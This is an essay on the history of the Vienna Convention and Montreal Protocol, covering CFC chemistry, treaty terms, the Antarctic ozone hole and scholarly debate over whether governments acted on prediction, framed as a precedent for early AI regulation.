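# The Montreal Protocol and action on predicted ozone loss: what it shows about regulating AI before harm is proven

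## The ozone problem and the two treaties

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987, two and a half years after the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer had committed them to study the problem together. Its main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of very stable industrial chemicals. When governments agreed to cut CFCs, scientists still disagreed about how much ozone was disappearing and why. For that reason, people who want governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence before serious harm is proven often cite the protocol as a precedent.

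### The ozone layer and the 1974 hypothesis

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists measure the amount overhead in Dobson units, and a typical reading of about 300 units corresponds to a layer of pure ozone only three millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. The amount varies naturally by season and latitude, as Rowland (2006) showed by plotting readings from four stations, from Leningrad to Huancayo in Peru.

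The radiation of most concern is UV-B, with wavelengths of about 290 to 320 nanometres. Some of it reaches the ground even through a healthy ozone layer, and more gets through if the layer thins. Judging by the research programme they attached to the Vienna Convention, governments feared that more UV-B could cause skin cancers, affect the immune system, damage crops and forests, and harm the plankton on which fisheries depend.

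CFCs came into use because they did not burn, corrode equipment or kill people, as earlier refrigerants could. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, Freon, DuPont's brand of CFC, had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market by 1938. DuPont then found that it also worked well as a propellant, and by 1968 annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion. Manufacturers also used CFCs in foams and solvents. Halons, related chemicals that contain bromine, went into fire extinguishers.

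Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where all of this gas ended up and published their answer in the journal *Nature* in June 1974. *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* uses "sink" in the chemist's sense of a process that removes a gas from the air.

Their argument starts from the stability that made CFCs so useful. As Rowland and Molina (1975), in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment*, put it in a longer review, the molecules are chemically inert and dissolve poorly in water. Ordinary reactions in the lower atmosphere therefore do not break them down, and rain does not wash them out. They accumulate, and over years the mixing of the air carries some of them up into the stratosphere. Once a molecule has risen above most of the ozone, it meets short-wave ultraviolet light that never reaches the air below, because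 the ozone absorbs it. This light has enough energy to knock a chlorine atom off the molecule. For CFC-12, one of the two most common types, the reaction is:

CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The loose chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the reactions in the last two lines turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it acts as a catalyst and can start again. According to Columbia University teaching material, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules. That figure is best read as an order of magnitude, since it depends on how soon another reaction binds the chlorine, but it explains how a trace gas from spray cans could threaten the ozone layer.

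In 1974 this was a prediction based on laboratory chemistry and calculation. Nobody had measured a loss of ozone caused by CFCs. But CFCs rise slowly and last for decades, so those already in the air would keep carrying chlorine to the stratosphere long after production stopped. If governments waited until a loss was measured, they would be too late to prevent the further losses from CFCs released in the meantime.

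### Vienna, March 1985: research and a promise to keep talking

The Vienna Convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later protocols. Thirty-six states took part in the conference that adopted it on 22 March 1985. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the talks, and its *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) contains no limit on any chemical. The parties undertook to carry out research, observe the ozone layer systematically, and exchange scientific, commercial and legal information, including figures on production capacity and use. They also agreed to help one another acquire alternative technologies. CFCs appear only in an annex, which lists them with methane, carbon dioxide, water and other substances "thought to have the potential" to alter the ozone layer. The substances are expressly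 listed in no order of priority.

Article 2 gave the parties a general but loose duty to act. They were to take "appropriate measures" against harm "resulting or likely to result" from human activities that modify the ozone layer, and to adopt controls on activities found to have, or to be likely to have, adverse effects. So the governments of 1985 had accepted likely harm, and not only proven harm, as grounds for action. They had not settled who would decide that harm was likely, or how much anyone would then have to cut.

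A working group had failed to finish a CFC protocol in time for the Vienna conference, so the conference passed a separate resolution. Delegates asked UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, to reconvene the negotiators and authorised him to call a diplomatic conference "if possible in 1987" to adopt a protocol. They also asked for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls. In the meantime, they urged every state to control its own CFC emissions "to the maximum extent practicable". Japan's delegation stated for the record that any decision on whether to continue work on a protocol should await the results of UNEP's scientific coordinating committee, and that each country should decide for itself how to control emissions.

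With this resolution, governments set a target year for a CFC protocol before British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. Scheduling a conference did not commit them to agree on anything there, however, and Japan's objection shows how little the resolution bound anyone.

Tractatenblad's *Verdrag van Wenen ter bescherming van de ozonlaag* (1985), the Dutch government's edition of the convention, lists 20 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and the European Economic Community as signing on 22 March 1985. Britain signed on 20 May. In a December 1987 note for the series Citation Classic (1987), Rowland mistakenly placed the convention's adoption in October 1985, which would put it after the ozone hole was reported.

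### Montreal, September 1987: the terms of the protocol

Much was still undecided shortly before the Montreal conference. In the draft UNEP circulated beforehand, the lawyers had supplied the structure of the control article, and Tolba had filled in all its figures himself after informal consultations in Brussels on 29 and 30 June. According to the conference's final act, UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the title of the draft the conference considered still had square brackets around "and Other Ozone Depleting Substances". Fifty-five states and the European Economic Community took part in the three-day meeting.

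The 1987 protocol covers two groups of substances, five CFCs (11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) and three halons (1211, 1301 and 2402). Each substance has an ozone-depleting potential, which is the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. The potential is 0.8 for CFC-113 and 10 for halon-1301. The protocol lists halon-2402's potential as "to be determined", so governments had agreed to control that chemical before they had a figure for how much damage it did. HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's later printing, gives the figure as 6.0.

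The weights matter because the limits apply to each group of gases as a whole, not to each gas. A state multiplies its tonnage of each gas by that gas's weight and adds up the results for the group. A country that consumed 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 has a calculated level of 180 for that year. If it gives up CFC-11 and changes nothing else, its level falls to 80, which is less than half. States could therefore cut first where substitutes were easiest to find. They could not offset CFCs against halons, because each group has its own total.

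The protocol defines "consumption" as production plus imports minus exports. The limits below are percentages of each party's 1986 level, and their dates follow from the protocol's entry into force on 1 January 1989.

| Starting date | Substances | Consumption limit | Highest permitted production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | CFCs | 100% | 110% |
| 1 January 1992 | Halons | 100% | 110% |
| 1 July 1993 | CFCs | 80% | 90% |
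| 1 July 1998 | CFCs | 50% | 65% |

Producers could use the extra allowance in the last column only to supply the basic domestic needs of developing countries or to take over output from another party so that production could move to more efficient plants. Another clause let a state add to its 1986 baseline the output of factories that were under construction or contract before 16 September 1987 and provided for in its national legislation before 1 January 1987. The 1987 text required a freeze on halons but no cuts, and it required CFCs to be cut by only half, although its preamble names the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the "ultimate objective".

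Developing countries could delay each of these steps by ten years as long as they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person each year. The other parties agreed to help them obtain substitutes and to facilitate aid and credit for this purpose, but the 1987 text does not specify amounts.

The trade rules gave states outside the treaty a reason to join. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. Bans on products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, would follow once the parties had listed them. Within five years, the parties also had to determine whether they could restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them. From 1993, developing-country parties could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties. Other parties still could, but they could no longer subtract those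 exports when calculating their own consumption, so every tonne exported to a non-party used up part of their domestic allowance. A non-party could avoid the import bans by showing that it complied with the treaty's controls.

The protocol could enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states or regional organisations, together accounting for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The Vienna Convention, which needed twenty ratifications, also had to be in force. The two-thirds rule protected the large consumers, since none of them would have to start cutting while most of the others stayed out. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, an entry in the Dutch government's online Treaty Database, shows that the United States ratified in April 1988, but that the Community and seven of its members, including Britain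 and West Germany, ratified only on 16 December, sixteen days before the protocol was due to take effect.

The negotiators also included a way to revise the controls. Starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, the parties had to reassess them in light of current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, after receiving reports from expert panels. If consensus failed, two-thirds of the parties voting could tighten the limits on the listed chemicals, as long as they represented half of the parties' total consumption, and the decision would bind even those who had voted against it. Cancelling the final cut to 50 per cent, the treaty's largest step, was somewhat harder, because the two-thirds majority had to represent two-thirds of consumption.

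Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, according to the lists printed by HMSO and kept by the Treaty Database. Some accounts give 46, but that is the total for the whole year in which the protocol was open for signature. The Soviet Union took part in the conference but did not sign until 29 December. Its delegate wanted room for earlier trade commitments and time to examine clauses written in the last days of the talks. China attended as a participant and India as an observer, and neither joined until the 1990s.

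### The order of events, 1974 to 1990

The last date below, for the amendment governments agreed in London, comes from the entry *Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* in LegaCarta, a database of trade-related treaties.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish the CFC hypothesis |
| 26 March 1980 | The European Community adopts its first decision on CFCs |
| **22 March 1985** | **20 states and the Community sign the Vienna Convention** |
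| **May 1985** | **British scientists publish the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole** |
| **16 September 1987** | **24 states and the Community sign the Montreal Protocol** |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific review, reports that ozone has declined over populated latitudes |
| 22 September 1988 | The Vienna Convention enters into force |
| 1 January 1989 | The Montreal Protocol enters into force |
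| 29 June 1990 | Governments amend the protocol in London |

The Antarctic ozone hole was reported after governments signed the Vienna Convention but before they signed the Montreal Protocol, and most of the argument about the treaties is over what this sequence shows about why they acted. Perhaps they acted on the 1974 prediction and would have agreed to cuts in 1987 even without the hole. Perhaps the hole frightened them into it. Or the states that led the talks may have found that cuts would cost them little and protect them from considerable harm. The protocol's wording does not settle the question. Its preamble refers to "precautionary measures" and to effects that are "likely", and mentions neither Antarctica nor any measured loss, but diplomats choose preamble language that everyone can sign, so it is poor evidence of any government's motives.

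If a well-supported prediction was enough to bring governments to binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, advocates of early AI regulation have a real precedent, and their task is to make forecasts about AI as good as the ozone forecasts were. The precedent is much weaker if governments needed a visible shock or cheap substitutes before they would act, because the worst harms of AI are still forecasts and its leading developers expect to give up a great deal by holding back.

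## The case that governments acted on a prediction

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, believed that governments had done something new by accepting costs to prevent a harm that was only theoretical. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), his testimony to a US Senate committee, he called the treaty "preventive action on a global scale" and contrasted it with earlier environmental agreements, which had responded to damage already done.

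He supported this by listing the evidence the negotiators lacked. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. The few measurements of UV-B at ground level showed a decrease. During the talks, he said, most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

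Benedick had an interest in this version, since it makes his own achievement look bolder, but he was already giving it soon after the signing. Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, cites an article that Benedick published in the *Washington Post* less than four months after the signing, titled "The Ozone Treaty: Acting Before the Disaster". His deputy at Montreal, the trade official Robert Reinstein, remembered the talks differently. In an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories, Reinstein dwells on trade rules and calls the discovery of the ozone hole one of the big events affecting the negotiations.

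Mostafa Tolba of UNEP had argued for acting on the theory well before anyone knew of the ozone hole. In 1982 he warned governments that if they waited for observations to turn it into "unchallengeable fact", the extra ultraviolet light would be "a legacy we will pass on to future generations". Liam Morris's *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* quotes this appeal, along with Tolba's later description of ozone loss as an issue "still shrouded in scientific uncertainties" when governments took it up. The 1982 appeal is the better evidence because hindsight could not have influenced it. But it shows only what Tolba believed, and most governments were not yet persuaded.

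Stephen Andersen, director of research at the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, and his collaborators make the largest claims. Canan, Andersen and colleagues write in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2015) that both ozone treaties "embraced" the precautionary principle before scientists had settled cause and effect. Morris, who wrote under Andersen's supervision, calls the protocol the "first complete application" of that principle to the global environment. Andersen and his co-authors present the protocol in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) as proof that people can organise to protect the global commons.

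Morris calls the application complete because countries have now phased out over 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. That figure measures how the treaty turned out, so it is weak evidence of why governments signed in 1987. The cuts they agreed to that year were far smaller, and they agreed to the rest after scientists had measured ozone losses and traced them to these chemicals.

### The argument in steps

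Precautionary reasoning is the view that serious or irreversible harm may justify action before the science is certain. Applied to CFCs, it goes like this:

1. A large loss of ozone would do grave harm in every country.
2. CFCs last for decades and nobody can take them back out of the stratosphere, so governments cannot make up for a late start.
3. Proof means a measured loss, and by then further losses are unavoidable.

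A government that waits for proof therefore chooses to accept those further losses, even if waiting feels like making no decision.

Good chemical evidence supports the argument's steps about time. In a notice in the Federal Register (1987), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the atmospheric lifetime of some CFCs at over 120 years. The agency wrote that if the ozone layer thinned, recovery would take many decades to over a century.

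Gérard Mégie (2006) calculated in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change* that, on average, about ten years passed between the production of a CFC and its effect on ozone. Spray cans released the gas at once, but refrigerators held it for years and rigid foams for decades, and the gas then needed another three to five years to reach the stratosphere. The first trends that scientists saw in the mid-1980s therefore reflected only emissions from before 1970, less than a quarter of the total by then, and the rest would go on to cause more damage.

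Mégie, a French atmospheric scientist, also compared CFC production with the rate at which the stratosphere could remove chlorine. The stratosphere could remove the chlorine from about 200,000 tonnes of CFCs a year without going above two parts per billion, the concentration at which the Antarctic hole appeared. By 1987 industry was making about a million tonnes a year. Each year of inaction added about as much chlorine as the stratosphere could remove in five years, so on this arithmetic ten years of indecision led to fifty years of imbalance. The ratio is rough, because chlorine is removed faster as more of it builds up, but it explains why Mégie thought a lost decade so damaging.

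Benedick added that chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone before the springtime collapse began. Someone watching the ozone record for a gradual warning would have seen none. This threshold effect strengthens the general case for precaution, but it cannot have been anyone's reason for signing in 1987, because scientists had not yet worked it out.

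Anyone could also use the argument above against any long-lived chemical simply by imagining a disaster. It is persuasive only if the feared mechanism is plausible and the loss from acting is tolerable. Molina and Rowland had supplied the mechanism in 1974. On the loss from acting, Morris quotes Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who weighed "negligible benefit" against "possible catastrophic risk" and found the choice easy. But Schmidt was talking about spray cans, and few people would have called the benefits of refrigeration negligible.

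Mégie estimated the cost of acting earlier. In his scenario, governments halve CFC production in 1978, from 800,000 tonnes to 400,000, and halve it again within a decade. Chlorine then levels off in the early 1990s at about 1.9 parts per billion, just low enough to avoid the ozone hole. With future costs discounted at 5 per cent a year, this path costs about 13 per cent more than the $256 billion he estimates for the path governments actually took. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, it costs about 3 per cent more. Ministers in 1978 did not have these estimates, which Mégie made after industry had found its substitutes. If they are even roughly right, though, they count against Morris's word "complete", since governments that had fully applied precaution would have made deep cuts in 1978 and prevented the hole.

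The best-known statement of the precautionary principle was written five years after Montreal, in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration (1992). States agreed there that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures". The delegates of 1987 could not have applied Principle 15, because it did not yet exist, though Morris presents it as the official definition of the principle "as applied in the Montreal Protocol". They had the word "precautionary" in their own preamble and some national traditions, such as the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, which Morris traces to the 1970s. The ozone treaties may well have influenced the Rio Declaration. But what governments did before May 1985 is better evidence for the role of prediction, because until then nobody outside a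 small British team knew that ozone was disappearing over Antarctica.

### The spray-can bans of the 1970s

Some governments restricted CFCs when the only evidence against the chemicals came from laboratory chemistry and models. Morris reports that Molina and Rowland called in December 1974 for a ban on CFCs as propellants in hairspray, deodorants and pesticides. The US Congress had already begun to act. Roger Pielke writes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that it opened hearings before the end of that year. A task force set up under President Gerald Ford then concluded that CFC releases were "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended that federal agencies start drafting restrictions.

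Russell Peterson, chair of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, argued that chemicals should not have the constitutional rights of citizens and are "not innocent until proven guilty". He had spent 26 years as a chemist at DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of the industry. In 1976 a report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's finding and forecast a substantial loss of ozone over the following century. Pielke writes in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* that the report lent support to the ban that followed.

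EPA and the FDA published rules on 17 March 1978 that prohibited CFC propellants in all but "essential" uses. (Morris dates the ban to 1976.) Aerosols had accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption in the early 1970s, and EPA later estimated that the rules cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 per cent. According to Morris, Canada and a few Nordic countries also banned specified uses within a few years of the American decision.

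A prediction was therefore enough to make several governments sharply cut one use of CFCs, and the later discovery of the ozone hole cannot explain those cuts. The bans were also easy to accept. American consumers had begun boycotting CFC sprays in 1975, and manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-on sticks or other propellant gases. Pielke points out that Congress dealt with "nonessential" uses first because restricting them imposed little or no cost, and put off the uses that had no substitute. Those uses kept growing, and EPA reported that by 1987 total CFC production had passed its pre-1974 level. The bans show that some governments would act on a forecast when doing so cost little, but not what they would have done about refrigerators and solvents.

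### The Clean Air Act and the NRDC lawsuit

In 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to allow regulation based on predicted harm to the ozone layer. Section 157(b) let the head of EPA regulate anything that "in his judgment may reasonably be anticipated to affect the stratosphere", if that effect may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

The test has two links, from the chemical to the ozone layer and from the ozone layer to people, and each requires only a reasonable expectation. EPA said in its 1987 notice that its administrator did not have to prove that a substance depletes ozone before regulating it. Under this standard, a manufacturer could not defeat a rule merely by showing that instruments had recorded no ozone loss. EPA also cited a 1977 House report to show that Congress had chosen to allow regulation knowing that scientists were unsure whether ozone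 was declining.

Congress did limit this precaution by requiring the regulator to consider the feasibility and cost of any controls. The law is still the strongest document supporting the case that governments acted on a prediction, because it is binding, deals expressly with uncertainty, and predates the discovery of the ozone hole by eight years. Pielke attributes its wording largely to Radford Byerly, a staff member of the House Science Committee.

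The power to act without proof did not always lead to action. In October 1980 EPA published a notice discussing an immediate freeze on the production of certain CFCs, with tradable permits to allocate the production still allowed, but no freeze followed. Forecasts of ozone loss fell as new models included other gases, such as methane and carbon dioxide, that could partly offset the effect of chlorine. World use of CFCs was also fairly flat in the early 1980s, partly because of a weak economy. EPA later wrote that these developments had made the problem seem less urgent.

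The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, then sued to make EPA regulate. The docket number of the case, *NRDC v. Thomas*, shows that it was filed in 1984, so it also came before the news from Antarctica. In the settlement, as later extended, EPA promised that by 1 December 1987 it would either propose regulations or explain why it would not, and that it would take final action by 1 August 1988.

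NRDC had won an end to indefinite postponement but not a promise of controls, since EPA could still have met the deadline by explaining why none were needed. By late 1987 the agency would have to defend either choice in public, under a standard that did not allow it to cite lack of proof. An international treaty was an attractive solution because CFCs released in one country thin the ozone over all the others, and EPA considered an international agreement essential for full protection. The proposed rule that EPA published on 14 December 1987 used the Montreal Protocol's limits, which would take effect only if the United States ratified the treaty and it entered into force.

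### How a forecast became policy

A forecast from one Californian laboratory came to shape the policy of dozens of governments. Haas, a political scientist, credits what he calls an epistemic community, a network of specialists in several countries who share an understanding of a problem and a view of what to do about it. He based his account on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters, and on UNEP and State Department files.

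In Haas's account, the members of this network gathered the evidence and passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers. They then helped both groups write their policies, sometimes by persuading individuals and sometimes by what he calls the "capture" of decision-making channels. Their most important success was winning over the United States and DuPont, the largest producer. After that, other firms and governments faced different choices, whatever they thought of the chemistry.

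*The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart published by the Belgian university UCLouvain, gives an idea of who belonged to the network. It includes Molina and Rowland, Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, Robert Watson of NASA, Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey, and two senior State Department officials, John Negroponte and Benedick himself.

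This makes Haas's thesis harder to test. If the chief American negotiator belongs to the network, the network influenced the American position more or less by definition. Haas has to show that such officials held their views because of the science, and would have held them in other jobs. Haas was also close to one side of the quarrel. In a footnote he blames the tension between the network and its opponents on the opponents' inability to grasp the complex research, and reports that a scientist from a non-governmental organisation called them "Martians". Still, his account has one great advantage over a simple story of discovery and response, because it names people who could turn a paper in *Nature* into a negotiating brief.

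Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), puts more weight on joint scientific assessments than on the people involved. He argues that a scientific claim, however well known and well verified, did not change what governments and firms did until an authoritative assessment had endorsed it. The assessments worked by narrowing the dispute over chemistry, which negotiators could have continued indefinitely as long as each side could cite its own experts.

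*Atmospheric Ozone 1985* was the assessment that mattered for Montreal. Benedick told the Senate that some 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year and produced three volumes totaling nearly 1,100 pages. A chronology by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, lists no other international assessment between 1981 and the signing of the protocol. The sponsors included NASA, UNEP, the West German research ministry and the Commission of the European Communities, so European officials who opposed cuts could hardly dismiss it as American science.

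The assessors found no statistically significant change in the total amount of ozone overhead, but they gave the negotiators an agreed account of how chlorine behaves and how uncertain the forecasts were. Benedick called such a common body of data and analysis "the prerequisite for a political solution", and he says he forbade his delegation to exaggerate the science so that opponents could not use the exaggerations against them.

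The project began in 1984, so the ozone hole cannot have prompted it. According to Parson's chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), major changes in scientific understanding, including the explanation of the Antarctic losses, also came after the protocol was adopted. On his reading, governments agreed to the first cuts based on a shared forecast.

### Grundmann's objection

Reiner Grundmann, a sociologist at the University of Nottingham, thinks in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) that accounts of this kind rest on a mistaken view of politics, in which knowledge leads naturally to action. He calls this view the linear model. He names Benedick, Haas and Tolba among those who explain the Montreal Protocol by saying that science spoke "with one voice" and so pushed the sceptics aside.

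Grundmann has two main objections to the claim that science drove the treaty. The first is that perhaps the most important scientific report on long-term ozone loss came from the Ozone Trends Panel in 1988, too late to have influenced the treaty. He also reads the panel as agreeing on the decline but not on its causes, although Benedick told the Senate that it had implicated CFCs and halons beyond dispute. The second objection concerns commercial interests. The spray-can ban had hurt American CFC producers, who complained that their European competitors now had an unfair advantage in world markets. Grundmann thinks this may explain why American producers reconsidered their opposition to controls from 1986, while European producers went on resisting and cited scientific uncertainty. Both had access to the same scientific assessment and should have drawn the same conclusion from it if the science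 had decided their positions.

Defenders of the prediction can easily reply that the panel's reporting after the treaty counts only against the claim that governments waited for scientific consensus. Benedick's main argument is that they did not wait. Pielke, who rejects the linear model as firmly as Grundmann does, also writes that political action on ozone "came well before consensus". He doesn't think public alarm drove the action instead. In an American poll taken around the end of 1987, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

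Benedick, Haas and Parson can also deny that they hold the linear model. Benedick said it was "not sufficient" for scientists merely to publish, and that they had to work directly with officials and diplomats. The network Haas described gained influence partly by taking over decision-making channels. Parson starts from the observation that verified claims changed nothing on their own. Grundmann's criticism applies more to speeches at the protocol's anniversaries than to these three.

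The point about commercial interests is harder to answer. A defender can reply that American producers had a grievance only because their government had banned CFC sprays in 1978 on the basis of a forecast, and that in this sense the commercial motive grew out of the prediction. But a defender who says this concedes that by 1986 the prediction was no longer the only reason for action, and still has to explain why European governments, which had the same forecast, had to be pushed.

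The long pause before 1986 is a further difficulty. The forecast had been public since 1974 and American regulators had had the power to act on it since 1977, yet they added no controls for eight years after the spray-can ban. In a plan of January 1986, EPA said it was returning to the subject because world CFC production had been growing by about 5 per cent a year since 1983 and scientists now understood the link to ozone better. In its notice of December 1987, the agency still based its proposed rule on a risk assessment in line with the existing models, and described the Antarctic losses as preliminary evidence. This supports Benedick, but an agency that expects to defend a rule in court has good reason to rest it on settled science, whatever else influences its officials. The January 1986 plan also appeared eight months after British scientists had reported the ozone hole.

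## The case that the Antarctic ozone hole moved governments

The British report of the ozone hole appeared in *Nature* on 16 May 1985, eight weeks after governments signed the Vienna Convention. Many later accounts credit it with bringing them to Montreal. Burgess (2015), in *Benchmarks*, a short popular history, writes that efforts to regulate CFCs "gained little traction" until the discovery, after which world leaders "sprang into action". Grundmann and Karen Litfin, a political scientist, argue more carefully that the hole turned a remote forecast into a crisis, even though nobody yet knew its cause. If they are right, governments did not act on the 1974 prediction alone.

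### The measurements at Halley

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, which runs a station called Halley on the Antarctic coast. British Antarctic Survey's *Metadata about the BAS ozone data* places it at 75°35' south. Observers had measured ozone there since 1956 with a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument that stands on the ground and compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one strongly and the other weakly, so the difference between them shows how much ozone lies overhead. (Benedick told the Senate that the readings came from balloons, which is a mistake.)

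In the spring of 1984, the ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. October averages had once been near 300 Dobson units, so this was a drop to about 200. The decline began in the late 1970s.

In *Interview of Joseph Farman* (Norton, 1999), Farman recalled that when Shanklin brought him low October ozone averages in about 1983, he first suspected the instrument and wanted to be sure that its calibration had not drifted. The survey's staff calibrated its instruments on site, because shipping them more than 10,000 miles home to compare them with the world standard could do more harm than good. Farman also distrusted October averages, because the winds that enclose the polar air in winter break up on a different date each year, and ozone rises when they do.

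Comparing ozone readings from just before and just after the polar night convinced Farman that the decline was real. For roughly the first twenty years of the record, the two were about the same, but then the readings after the polar night became lower and kept falling. The first of these readings each year are less reliable because the Sun is still very low, and NERC's *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985* marks observations before 6 September as less accurate for this reason. But the October averages, which come from the reliable part of the season, showed the same decline. Readings at other times of year looked reasonable, so a faulty instrument was an unlikely explanation. Farman thought his team's slowness had even helped, because by 1984 the fall was large enough to see without statistics.

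NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been passing over the same region since 1978. According to the National Academies, it had recorded the drop in ozone, but nobody had yet analysed the data. By late 1984, however, a NASA group had made experimental maps of the low ozone. A popular story, which Benedick repeated to the Senate, instead holds that the satellite's computers automatically rejected the low readings as errors. Burgess says NASA discarded such readings from as far back as 1976, but the satellite did not begin measuring until 1978. In 1986 NASA scientists reported that the October minimum over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1979 and 1985.

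### What the 1985 paper claimed about CFCs

In the abstract of *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985), Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin are tentative about the cause. Circulation in the lower stratosphere was "apparently unchanged", so they considered chemical causes. They suggested that extreme cold from midwinter until several weeks after the spring equinox made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to rising chlorine. The added chlorine would change the balance between two nitrogen oxides, and this, along with the way ultraviolet light reaches the polar stratosphere, "could account for" the losses.

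This argument relied on elimination and a possible mechanism. The team had measured ozone at Halley, but not the chlorine above it. Farman told Norton that Imperial Chemical Industries, the British CFC manufacturer, saw the paper before publication and objected that blaming CFCs was not good science. He agreed, but still blamed them because he could find no other change in the Antarctic atmosphere.

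He turned out to be right about chlorine and cold, but later research confirmed a different mechanism from the one he and his colleagues proposed. Retrospective accounts that say the 1985 paper proved CFCs were to blame therefore credit it with work that other people did over the next three years. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, similarly argues that the cause would still have been contentious even if the British and American teams had published together.

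Some accounts also get the sequence wrong. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* names Molina and Rowland's research and the discovery of the hole as the catalysts for an international response. It then identifies a UNEP plan adopted in 1977 as the first step of that response, eight years before the hole was discovered.

### From a thinning layer to a hole

Farman's paper drew little attention at first. In October 1985 the American embassy in London invited Farman to meet Robert Watson, the British chemist who ran NASA's research on the upper atmosphere and chaired the international ozone assessment. Watson wanted to show him the satellite maps. On 7 November the *New York Times* printed one of them, with shading that ran from white to black over Antarctica. The newspaper explained that the ozone at the centre would form a layer less than 0.19 centimetres (190 Dobson units) thick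 at ground-level pressure.

The article also used the phrase "ozone hole". Morris credits Rowland with the name, though it may have come from Donald Heath, the NASA scientist who supplied the map. The name is wrong if taken literally, because some ozone always remained and the layer filled in again later each year. The British team had written of "losses" and shown them in a graph.

Grundmann thinks the new name changed how people understood the problem. Until then they had pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin. A hole suggested sudden damage, and it held policymakers' attention more because nobody had expected it. He contrasts this with climate change, where campaigners have warned of so many disasters that few would be a surprise. NASA's maps strengthened the impression of sudden damage. Their makers grouped the readings into a few broad bands of colour, so a gradual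 decline looked like an edge, and by late 1985 they had animated the maps to show the hole opening and closing.

Litfin set out her argument in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). Parson (1997), reviewing the book in *International Environmental Negotiations*, explains that she began by testing Haas's theory of an expert network, but her evidence did not fit it. The experts did not fully agree, and what they knew did not point to any one policy. Turning the chemistry into a forecast also required an assumption about how fast CFC use would grow, and people could honestly interpret the same findings differently. In her view, science could still make a policy legitimate, but only after someone had interpreted it and explained why it mattered. Another review, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, describes this as a contest between rival claims to knowledge, in which framing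 was central.

In Litfin's account, the hole produced "a sense of crisis" that favoured the precautionary reading of uncertain science. Farman and colleagues noted that recent attempts to model human effects on ozone had suggested any change would stay small for at least another decade. Then a third of the springtime ozone over Halley disappeared, which no model had forecast. Opponents of controls had treated uncertainty as a reason to wait, assuming that the models, if anything, overstated future losses. The hole was plain evidence that the models could miss a very large loss, whether or not CFCs had caused it.

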